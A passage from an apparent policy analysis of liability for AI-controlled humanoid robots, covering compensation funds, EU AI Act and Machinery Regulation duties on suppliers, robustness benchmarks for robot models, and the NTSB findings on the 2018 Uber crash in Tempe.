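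Many countries already have workers' compensation, which pays an injured warehouse employee no matter who was to blame. It often pays less than a court would award, and it doesn't cover customers or visitors. New Zealand covers nearly all accidental injuries regardless of fault and bars most lawsuits for compensation. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, which it finances through a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents.

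A levy on each robot could finance a robot fund. If a country had 20,000 humanoids at work, and they injured 40 people a year at an average cost of €50,000 per injury, the fund would need €2 million a year, plus perhaps 10% for administration. The levy would then be €110 a robot each year, which the deployer or importer could pay locally. The international funds for oil spills from tankers work in much the same way. They collect from companies that receive the oil in member countries, so they can pay claims without first recovering money from a foreign shipowner.

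A flat levy would charge the maker of a safe robot as much as the maker of a dangerous one. If 10,000 robots of one type caused ten injuries a year and 10,000 of another caused 30, the fund could instead charge €55 for each robot of the first type and €165 for each of the second. This would give buyers a reason to choose the safer combination of model and body, and both suppliers a reason to improve their part. But it works only with large numbers of robots. With 500 of each type, the fund would expect about two injuries a year in total, too few to show reliably which type is safer.

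The funds Liu proposes would support workers and regions that lose out to automation, but would not compensate people injured by robots.

### Slow committees, new models and careless firms

Standards take a long time to write. ISO 25785-1 reached the working draft stage on 21 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, and was still only a committee draft a year later. By comparison, NVIDIA's AI model GR00T 1.7 was out of date within half a year. China recently made the first major update in more than three decades to its standards for harmonic gears, which many robot joints use, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

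A standard doesn't have to change with every model, though. A limit on how hard a robot may strike a person's head can stay the same for decades because it depends on human anatomy. The UN driving rules similarly set a required level of safety and let the manufacturer decide how to meet it. Perlo and colleagues also suggest that industry groups could write standards sooner than the large international bodies, although companies that write their own rules may be tempted to make them easy to meet.

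Updates are a harder problem for certificates than for standards. A laboratory that certifies a Unitree body with GR00T 1.7 learns little about how the same body behaves with GR00T 2, so strictly speaking it should repeat the 30,000 trials. Five model versions, four controller versions and three types of hand make 60 combinations to test.

Certifying the body's limits separately would help. If the controller limits the hands to 0.25 metres a second and the AI model cannot override it, that part of the certificate stays valid when the model changes. The laboratory would still need to retest whatever depends on the model's output, since a robot can drop a crate on someone's foot even at low speed. Regulators could also approve the company's process for testing updates and inspect it regularly. Members of WP.29 are considering adding provisions on software identification and updates to more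 of their car rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An inspector could use such an identifier on a robot to check, at least, whether the certified software was still running.

The most familiar objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay. If an insurer charges every integrator €100,000 whether or not it runs the €50,000 test, an integrator saves money by skipping the test, just as it did without insurance. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, raising the premium after a claim, or refusing cover until the customer has fixed a danger.

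These methods work best on the company that buys the policy, probably the integrator or the deployer. An insurer can visit a warehouse in Leipzig and check that the emergency stops work. It can also compare claims from 20 integrators and charge more for every robot that uses a model linked to more claims, which would reduce the model maker's sales. But to set the right price before the first accidents, it would need the model maker's test results and the body maker's failure records, and its contract with the integrator gives it no right to either.

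## Whether EU law makes suppliers give robot makers the safety information they need

An integrator needs the same records as an insurer, but sooner, because before it sells a robot it has to know how often the AI model fails to detect a person's hand and how hard the arm can strike. If the suppliers won't share this information, a law that holds the integrator responsible for the whole robot mostly punishes it for dangers it had no way to learn about.

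Article 25 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, created a duty to share such information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, made that duty more detailed and added fines, but stopped it from applying to most robots.

### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 concerns high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside assessment of that product. Annex III adds systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring or policing. The main duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider must manage the risks, document how the system works, test it and report serious accidents.

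According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online text of the law, another company takes over as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The first provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help its successor. Since July the law has specified that this help includes enough technical documentation to check compliance, the system's known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. Suppose a firm sells software that counts people near a conveyor belt, and an integrator adapts it to stop a robot when somebody comes close. If the firm knows that the software misses people who crouch, it would have to tell the integrator. But the firm has no duty to help if it clearly specified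 that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

This rule covers AI systems, and a model such as GR00T is not a system on its own, because it needs other software to do anything. Paragraph 4 of the article matters more for model makers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies part of it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the AI Act. The old wording covered "components" and left it unclear whether models counted, so the amendment added the words "AI model".

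Suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Physical Intelligence released openpi under the Apache licence, so the company would need an agreement only if openpi counts as a general-purpose AI model.

Paragraph 4 fits the body maker awkwardly because it applies to things "used or integrated in" an AI system, whereas a humanoid's body contains the AI system. Unitree's cameras and joint sensors might count as components because they supply data to the model, but its gearboxes probably don't. Even if Article 25 had applied in full, an integrator would have received much more information about the model than about the body.

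The amendment also set fines for breaching either duty, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. For a supplier with a turnover of €100 billion, the limit would be €3 billion.

The fines apply to "providers and operators", which may leave out some suppliers. The AI Act's definition of an operator, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes manufacturers, importers and deployers but not companies that supply only components. A company that supplies only a narrow model might therefore be required to make the agreement but not face a fine for failing to.

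Suppliers don't have to provide this information yet, because Article 25 starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

### How far the duty travels up the supply chain

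Article 25 describes an agreement between two parties, but a robot's software may pass through four or five. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) considers how the duty would work in practice. Schnurr, a professor of information systems at Regensburg, wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. Apple and Microsoft, which supply AI to other companies, were among the CERRE members that supported the series.

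If every supplier had to deal directly with the provider of the finished system, the provider might have to sign agreements with companies it had never heard of. Schnurr would instead let the information pass along the existing chain of contracts. An integrator would ask the company that sold it the software, and that company would ask its own suppliers. The law has almost no rules for those earlier links, so each company would have to secure the information in its own contracts.

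Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. A supplier could rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless its marketing or other conduct showed that it had accepted them. These limits are sensible for a web-search company whose service a robot happens to use, but they could leave a large gap for robot models. An integrator that downloads GR00T and clicks to accept a licence has some kind of contract with NVIDIA, but hardly one about a particular warehouse robot.

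Schnurr also proposes that the more a component shapes the risks of the finished system, the more its supplier should have to disclose. This proposal fits robots better. A model that chooses every movement of a 70-kilogram machine would call for nearly the most disclosure. Its maker might have to describe the risks it had found, the tests it had run, the conditions in which performance drops and the incidents other customers had reported. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show its most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party, much as German car suppliers let customers read some documents only on the supplier's premises. Showing it to a regulator would need official guidance, because Article 25 requires suppliers to give the information to the provider.

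Schnurr's companion paper, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), points out that a company that modifies somebody else's system has no clear duty to tell the original provider. NVIDIA might never learn that a customer had retrained its model to lift patients, and so couldn't warn that customer of a danger. It is also unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk modifications is exempt only from the duty to help a successor, or also from the requirement to have a written agreement.

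Official guidance could settle some of this. The Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the AI supply chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission's AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms.

### How the July amendment took machines out

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk rules apply alongside the laws in Section A, but the Act leaves nearly everything to the laws in Section B, such as those on cars and aircraft. The July amendment moved the Machinery Regulation, which covers humanoid robots, from Section A to Section B.

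Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 6(1) determines which systems are high-risk. The new Article 60a lets member states allow tests in real-world conditions. Articles 102 to 112 mainly amend other EU laws and deal with older systems and future reviews. Three articles on supervised test schemes apply only once the product law includes the AI requirements. Article 25 is not among them, so the integrator of an ordinary warehouse humanoid gets neither the handover nor the written agreement it requires.

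The AI requirements are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. Under the European Union's amendment, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect, where relevant, the parts of the AI Act that the amendment lists.

| AI Act articles | Subject | Must the new machinery rules reflect them? |
|---|---|---|
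| 8 to 15 | Risk management, training data, records, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security | Yes |
| 17 and 19 | Quality management and keeping logs | Yes |
| 25 | Information from suppliers | No |
| 72 and 73 | Monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents | Yes |

The Commission therefore doesn't have to reproduce Article 25, and it probably couldn't do so fully. It can add "health and safety requirements" to the annex on how manufacturers must design and build their machines, but a duty on an American software company to sign a contract with a German customer doesn't look like such a requirement. The Commission must also keep protection consistent with the AI Act, which supports going further, but a firm duty on suppliers would be legally safer in a law passed by the European Parliament and the member states.

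From August 2028, the integrator will probably have to document how the developer of its AI model chose the training data and how accurate the model is. The developer has this information but will have no matching duty to provide it.

### Which robot software the change affects

The loss is smaller than it appears for some robots, because their AI models may never have been high-risk. In May the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which create no new obligations, as the lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) explain. The guidelines give the example of a camera system, plainly a safety component, that spots a person in a robot's work area and stops or slows the machine.

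The draft's definition covers AI with a safety purpose and also AI whose failure would endanger people, such as software that closes a lift's doors efficiently but might close them on somebody. A robot's action model that only moves crates has no safety purpose, but it is much like the lift software. The July amendment kept the part of the definition that covers AI whose failure would endanger people.

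The second condition, an outside assessment of the product, is harder to meet. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, but not for humanoids as such. The action model probably falls under the high-risk rules if the integrator relies on it to avoid people, but probably not if an ordinary laser scanner detects people and stops the robot, however badly the model might behave. The amendment therefore took the most away from integrators who rely on the model for safety, although they most need to know how it fails.

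### Robots that stay under the AI Act

Some robots remain in Section A because a different product law covers them. A robot pet for small children is a toy, and a motorised frame that helps a patient walk is a medical device. An inspection robot for a refinery may come under the rules on equipment for explosive atmospheres. If the AI in such a robot is a safety component and the product law requires an outside assessment, Article 25 will apply from August 2028.

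That could still change. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws in Section A already give equal or better protection. It may then limit AI Act duties, including those in Article 25, for those products.

Almost every modern robot has Wi-Fi, which makes it radio equipment, and radio equipment is still in Section A. But the amendment largely prevents robots from qualifying on that basis. It excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of interference or other risks unrelated to health and safety. Radio law also generally lets manufacturers assess ordinary safety themselves.

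IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine-safety software, points out that a machine's AI can still be high-risk under Annex III because of how it is used. Suppose a warehouse robot also measures how quickly the people around it work, and the employer uses the scores to decide whom to promote. Annex III covers this kind of monitoring, so from December 2027 the supplier of that software would have to enter into a written agreement. The supplier of the software that moves the robot's arm would not, unless the same AI system did both jobs.

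### What the Machinery Regulation requires instead

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It puts nearly all the responsibility on the manufacturer, the company that makes the machine or has it made and sells it under its own name. The manufacturer must assess the risks, meet the safety requirements, prepare technical documentation and declare that the machine complies.

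A company can also buy what the law calls partly completed machinery, which can't perform a specific task alone and is meant only for building into something else. Its maker must give the next company in the chain a declaration listing the safety requirements it has met, along with assembly instructions for incorporating the part safely. American law requires a similar document for unfinished trucks.

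The Regulation treats a machine as complete even when the only thing missing is the software for the task its manufacturer intended. A humanoid that can already walk under remote control but lacks its task software is probably a complete machine, so its maker must carry out the full assessment and provide instructions that disclose the remaining dangers. The rules for partly completed machinery fit better if a body maker sells only a pair of arms for mounting on someone else's base.

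An importer must check that a foreign manufacturer has done the assessment, prepared the documents and marked the robot properly. The importer must also put its own name and address on the robot. If it sells the robot under its own brand, it takes on all the manufacturer's duties.

So does anyone who substantially modifies a machine in the course of business. A modification, which can be digital, counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new danger or increases an existing one. It must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Retraining a robot to sort parcels faster might not count, but retraining it to carry heavy crates among people probably would if it then needed a new sensor connected to its emergency stop.

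The Regulation already has some rules for machine learning. A control system that learns or changes its own behavior must not take the machine beyond its defined task and range of movement. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and someone must be able to correct the machine at any time. If sensor data controls safety-related operations, the documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how it was developed and tested. The manufacturer of the finished robot must provide this description, but perhaps only its supplier can write it.

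Software can be a safety component under this law too, and a company that sells it separately has a manufacturer's duties. But the definition is narrower than the AI Act's. Schnurr notes that a safety component is something the machine can function without, or something an ordinary part could replace. A program sold separately to detect people would qualify, but GR00T almost certainly wouldn't, because the robot needs it to move.

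### Is a robot model a general-purpose model?

The AI Act might still help the integrator because it requires makers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, including a description of what it can and can't do. This duty applies whatever product the model goes into, so moving machinery to Section B should not affect it. The Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

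The law defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Models that do one narrow job, such as playing chess, don't qualify even if they exceed the computing threshold.

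A vision-language-action model generates robot movements, which are not on that list, so it fails the rough test no matter how much computing went into it. But the guidelines allow exceptions, and a model that can fold laundry, stack crates and pour tea could be one. Many vision-language-action models also contain a language model that the same company or another one trained earlier.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text or image). A language part with 3 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens would take 6 × 3 billion × 6 trillion operations, or about 1.1 × 10²³. That is just over the threshold, even before the model is trained to control a robot. A model maker could argue that it supplies the combined model for movement only. The Commission has not settled the question for robots,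 and both readings are reasonable.

Winning the argument might not help the integrator much. The required documentation includes the model's intended tasks, design, inputs and outputs, and the kind of data used to develop it. It need not include how often the robot fails to detect a hand in dim light. Makers of free and open-source models generally don't have to supply the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

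An integrator that retrains a general-purpose model could in principle become a model provider. The Commission's rough threshold is retraining that uses a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²³ operations, that would be about 3 × 10²², far more than retraining on a few hundred hours of crate-handling examples would use.

### A German integrator, an American model and a Chinese body

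Suppose an integrator in Leipzig buys a humanoid robot directly from Unitree in Hangzhou, downloads the AI model GR00T, retrains it to lift crates and installs it on the robot. In March 2027 the integrator sells the robot under its own name to a warehouse where people will work near it.

The integrator sells the finished robot under its own name, so it is the robot's manufacturer whether or not the retraining was a substantial modification. It may also have an importer's duties for the body, which it brought in from China. Unitree is the manufacturer of the body. NVIDIA has no role under the Machinery Regulation.

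If the integrator uses the retrained model to detect people and slow the arm, it will probably need an outside body to assess that function. If it uses a conventional scanner instead, it can probably assess the whole robot itself. Either way, it needs information from its suppliers. The table compares what the law gives it with what Article 25 would have given it from August 2028 if machinery had stayed in Section A and the model were high-risk.

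| What the integrator needs | Under Article 25 | Under the law that applies |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model misses a hand | NVIDIA would have to agree in writing to supply what compliance requires | Whatever the contract provides, plus general documentation if GR00T is a general-purpose model |
| Access to the model's tests | Part of the same agreement | Whatever the contract provides |
| The body's remaining dangers | Probably not covered | Unitree must describe them in its instructions |
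| How the controller enforces a speed limit | Possibly covered, if the controller is a component of the AI system | Authorities can ask the integrator for the program logic; it has no clear right to get it from Unitree |
| News of a fault in another customer's robot | Only if the agreement includes it | Unitree must correct a dangerous body and inform the authorities; no such product duty binds NVIDIA |

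EU law now requires Unitree, the Chinese body maker, to give the German integrator more safety information than it requires from the American model maker. A German authority might not be able to make Unitree comply, but it could at least stop the sale of bodies without the right documents.

The integrator can try to get the rest of the safety information by contract. If NVIDIA refuses, the integrator can rely on its own tests, an independent scanner and a speed limit in the controller. The new product liability rules may force NVIDIA to disclose its test results in court, but only after somebody has been hurt.

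### The argument over the change

Machine makers had complained about having to satisfy two laws at once. The European Union acknowledges this in the recitals of its amendment, which cite possible overlaps and the need for simpler rules. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, a manufacturer no longer has to put its AI safety component through one assessment under the AI Act and then the complete machine through another.

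Four European industry associations, whose members make products from machine tools to garden equipment, had also asked to delay the Machinery Regulation's own rules on machine learning by at least 24 months. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they argued that the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour" had not been finally settled. The complaint is fair, because it is unclear whether a robot model that learns in a laboratory and never changes after the sale is self-evolving, and the answer can decide whether the manufacturer must pay for an outside assessment.

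The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay, saying that AI with a safety function counts as high-risk for good reason and that an outside assessment is crucial. It was responding to the request for a delay, not the later move to Section B, and the Machinery Regulation still includes the outside assessment it defended. The associations left the AI request out of a revised paper in March and focused on cybersecurity, where they estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million per platform.

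That dispute was about timing and outside testing, and in IBF's account neither side raised what model suppliers must disclose. The complaint about double assessment is a good reason to put the technical requirements in one law, but not to drop the suppliers' duties, because a written agreement with NVIDIA doesn't make anyone assess the robot twice. Lawmakers could have kept the requirement for a written agreement and made it refer to the Machinery Regulation.

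A better argument for the change is based on the rules due by August 2028. If every robot maker in Europe must then document its model's training data and accuracy, a model maker that won't provide that information will lose all its European robot customers, not just one small integrator. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if the duties to share information are too heavy or uncertain, which would hurt integrators too.

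This commercial pressure works best before the sale. Schnurr expects voluntary cooperation to be weakest after a serious incident. By then the integrator may have 200 robots running on the model, and the model maker's lawyers may be advising it to say as little as possible.

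## Whether a failure can be traced to the model, the body or their combination

Even if the integrator in Leipzig gets its suppliers' records after an accident, it still has to find out what went wrong. If the companies want to share the loss according to who caused it, somebody has to identify the cause, and a robot can make the same dangerous movement for different reasons.

### One movement, four causes

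A humanoid robot is lifting crates off a conveyor belt next to a worker. Its hand comes down 10 centimetres to the left of a crate and crushes the worker's fingers.

The AI model may have mistaken the worker's glove for the crate's handle. Or the command may have arrived late. If the belt moves at half a metre a second, a delay of 200 milliseconds would make the robot reach 10 centimetres from the crate. A faulty sensor in the shoulder joint could cause the same miss, because an error of 10 degrees moves the end of a 60-centimetre arm by about 10 centimetres. Or a cleaner may have knocked the camera. If it turned by 6 degrees, a crate one metre away would appear about 10 centimetres from its true position.

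| Cause | What the records would contain | Who might be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | A good image, a bad target, and an arm that obeyed | The model maker, or whoever retrained the model |
| Late command | A sensible command for an image that was out of date | The supplier of the computer or network, or the integrator |
| Faulty joint sensor | A sensible command, and a controller reading that wrongly puts the hand on target | The body maker, or whoever maintains the robot |
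| Knocked camera | A shifted image, a target that matches it, and an arm that obeyed | The integrator or the deployer |

A faulty part may leave a normal record. A controller with a bad joint sensor will log that the arm went where it should have. A camera knocked out of position produces almost the same log as a wrong choice by the model, so investigators would have to measure the camera's angle before anyone straightens it.

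### Tests that change the camera, the pose or the wording

Researchers have measured how much such changes matter, mostly in simulation. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They changed the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality and the layout of the objects. They then turned these changes into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks, which other teams have since used.

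One of the ten, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of the original tasks. On the new benchmark, it completed 56.4% when the camera had moved and 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose. Newer models do much better. *CogACT2* (2026) reports results for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model that outperforms π0.5 overall.

| Model | Camera moved | New starting pose | New wording | New lighting | All seven changes |
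|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 85.0% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 88.7% | 69.6% |
| π0.5 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 80.8% | 96.2% | 84.4% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 87.8% |

Progress is uneven. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) handled most changes but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. GR00T N1.7, from the generation of software NVIDIA announced with its reference humanoid, fell to 38.4% in the robot category of *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026).

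*RoboSeed* (2026) warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so the table does not show that cameras cause more accidents than lighting. Some of the changes in LIBERO-Plus move the camera by up to 75 degrees around the scene, far more than a cleaner would by knocking it.

Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instruction did fairly little harm to performance, partly because models were ignoring it. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one set of tasks. When the team asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, models tended to carry on with the original task. A company that blames an accident on a badly worded order should therefore have to show that the robot was using the order at all.

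The team also tested two changes at once. Suppose a moved camera leaves a model with 60% of its normal successes and a new starting pose leaves it with 40%. If the two effects were independent, both changes together would leave it with 24%. In tests on OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes consistently reduced success more than this calculation predicts. Two suppliers could each test a small deviation and find the result acceptable, and the robot could still perform badly with both deviations.

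### Faults that exist only in the combination

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on who is to blame, because it kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup. The faults were twisted cameras, calibration errors, worn gripper pads and controllers running at the wrong speed, each at five levels of severity. Nine models made 881,500 attempts. Across the eight models that ran the full set, the success rate fell from 93% to 77% at the middle level and 51% at the highest.

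One fault rotated every movement by between 2 and 25 degrees, as if the arm had been badly calibrated against the camera. Averaged over the five levels, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 96.6% to 67.3%, while X-VLA fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%. This is probably because X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, so the arm can keep correcting itself. Most of the other models output a small movement from the current position, so their errors can add up. But moving the main camera reduced X-VLA to 29.5% and OpenVLA-OFT only to 59.0%.

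An integrator could fit X-VLA to a badly calibrated arm and never notice the fault. If the integrator later switched to OpenVLA-OFT, the robot would start missing the objects it reached for. The body maker could say that the arm had worked for a year, and the model maker that its model worked on everyone else's arms.

The controller's speed gives an even clearer example. The models had learned from a robot that received 20 commands a second. Between commands, the arm covered only about 17% of the commanded distance, so the models learned to command nearly the maximum, 5 centimetres, to move it less than one. At five commands a second, the arm had time to cover about 64%, or 3.2 centimetres, and it overshot. Success fell to about 15%. The models were issuing the commands they had learned to issue and the controller was following them, so the fault was in how the two were matched. Matching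 them is the integrator's job, but the integrator can check the match only if both suppliers disclose the command rate they assume.

In another test, Cui and colleagues gave the models false readings of the arm's position, and their success rates hardly changed, apparently because the models relied on their cameras. But when the researchers put errors of 2 centimetres into the controller's estimate of the position, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96% to 47% on one set of tasks. Investigators who have only a log of the readings sent to the model could therefore miss the fault that caused a failure.

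### When the delay comes from the computer

*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how delay affects a simulated robot. Using π0.5, the robot put a bowl on a plate moving at 10 centimetres a second in 71.5% of attempts with no delay, but in only 40.5% with a delay of 100 milliseconds. When it had to pick up a moving bowl instead, the same delay reduced its success rate only from 86.5% to 74%. When the target was almost still, even 200 milliseconds made little difference.

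The delay depends on the computer, the network and how many robots share the server. The team estimated about 73 milliseconds for NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor on board the robot and 218 for a distant server on a slow connection. With the best settings for each, the same π0.5 model, controlling the same arm, put the bowl on a slightly slower plate 84.5% of the time with the onboard computer and 41.5% with the distant server. A deployer that moved the model to a cheaper server could cause this drop without changing the robot.

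*vla.cpp* (2026) found that delay had almost no effect on a real robot. GR00T N1.7 controlled a two-armed ALOHA machine and succeeded in nine or ten of ten attempts with delays of up to two seconds. But ten attempts are too few to reliably detect a moderate effect, and delay should matter more when something in the scene is moving. A person's hand travelling at one metre a second, for example, moves 10 centimetres during a delay of 100 milliseconds.

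### The same model on another robot

Investigators can sometimes test a model on a second robot to see whether the fault recurs, provided the model works about equally well on both bodies. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a model trained on a six-jointed UR3 arm. It succeeded 63.9% of the time on that arm and 62.2% on a seven-jointed Flexiv arm. The model specified where the hand should go, and each robot set its own joint angles.

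Other models transfer badly. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) moved several from a simulated UR5 arm to a Fanuc arm. Models using the paper's own way of describing movements kept a high success rate, but the others failed completely until they had practised on the new arm. *Cloak* (2026) argues that the gripper's appearance decides whether a model transfers, and points out that in two earlier successful transfers the old and new grippers looked much the same to the wrist camera.

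The most worrying result is that a model can fail when moved between two robots of the same type. *SPACE* (2026) trained a model on the control commands of one Franka FR3 arm, where it succeeded 98% of the time. On a second FR3 with the same controller software, it succeeded 18% of the time. The suspected causes are wear, small manufacturing differences and details such as cable tension. A model trained with the paper's own method worked on the second arm too, so the problem is avoidable.

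That result complicates product liability. If both arms are within the maker's tolerances, neither has a manufacturing defect, and the model passed its tests on the first arm. A laboratory that tries to reconstruct an accident with another robot of the same type may also fail to reproduce it, or may produce a new fault.

### What simulation leaves out

Nearly all the large experiments ran in simulation because nobody could run 881,500 attempts on a real arm in a reasonable time. Perlo and colleagues describe the "reality gap", the difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in the physical world. A simulator is only as accurate as its model of friction, worn gears, loose cables and soft objects. Cui and colleagues used a single type of arm and introduced one fault at a time, but an old robot may have several at once.

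Testing on real robots adds other sources of error. *RoboChallenge* (2025) reports that measured success could swing from 0% to 100% between runs with the same objects, task and model, partly because of how the human tester set out the objects. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) found that the front camera on one station of a real test farm was misaligned for every model except one. The test was careful, yet it accidentally produced the sort of fault that LIBERO-RIG introduces on purpose.

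None of these experiments measures injuries. They record whether the robot completes its task, so a harmless dropped bowl counts as a failure, and a delivery in which the robot hits someone may count as a success. The results are good evidence that combinations of model and body fail in ways that the parts don't, but they don't show how often a warehouse robot will strike a person.

### How well can investigators name the cause?

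Attempts to diagnose failures after the event have worked best with detailed recordings. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) simulated a lock that a robot had to open with two hands, and introduced faults. The recorded motion of the mechanism was enough to identify the cause, even when several faults occurred at once. But the researchers had chosen the faults, so they knew what to look for.

The same paper reports, encouragingly for safety, that a simple rule repaired as many failures within two attempts as a method that was given the true cause. The rule tried the most likely correction first, then both corrections together. A company can therefore sometimes fix a robot without knowing which part was at fault, but it still needs to know that to divide the bill.

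Diagnosis is less reliable when the records are thinner. *Mind2Act World* (2026) sorted failures into problems of "mind", such as forgetting an item, and problems of physical execution. For a model called G0.5, fixed rules were enough to classify 38% of 8,470 failures, and 45% of those were classed as mind and 32% as execution. After an AI judge and human reviewers had reviewed the rest, the shares were 28% and 41%, so the more common kind of problem depended on the method. Both kinds can also come from the same AI model, so a court could not use this sorting to determine which company to blame.

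Looking inside the model hasn't solved the problem either. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) used π0.5's internal signals to explain the model's failures, but it identified the same type of failure as the simulator in only 33% of the cases it detected.

People can at least agree on how to label a failure. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers who did not know how the system was set up relabelled 30 failures, and their majority choice matched the original label in 27. But they were told to pick one main cause for each failure, and any single choice would be misleading for the mismatched controller above.

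### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best real example of a machine whose body and control system came from different companies is the Volvo XC90 that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own automated driving system and was testing the car with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings 20 months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

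Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h). It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had been worried about false alarms, so it had the software wait a second before acting. The software never braked hard, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

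The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies explained that their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that Volvo's brake unit could not prioritize commands if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome, so the true benefit may have been smaller. But after the crash Uber made Volvo's braking available alongside its own system, which suggests that the conflict could have been solved earlier.

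The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The board also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It said that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety, but it did not list Volvo as a cause.

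Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that a county prosecutor had already found no basis for charging Uber. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, so no civil court had to divide responsibility between the companies.

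The investigation went well compared with what can be expected in a robot case. Uber supplied a detailed log of what its system detected and decided. Volvo's units had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data from around the crash, which investigators used to check Uber's figures for the car's movement. The Volvo unit that would have recorded emergency braking held no data because the emergency braking system was off.

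Even so, the log was not enough to divide the blame. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force, and so would Volvo's brakes if the simulations were right. When any one of several precautions would have prevented an injury, even a perfect recording can't establish each party's share of the blame, so a court has to decide who had a duty to take which precaution. The court would also have to hear the evidence afresh, because US law bars the NTSB's reports from civil suits for damages.

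### Accidents with humanoids

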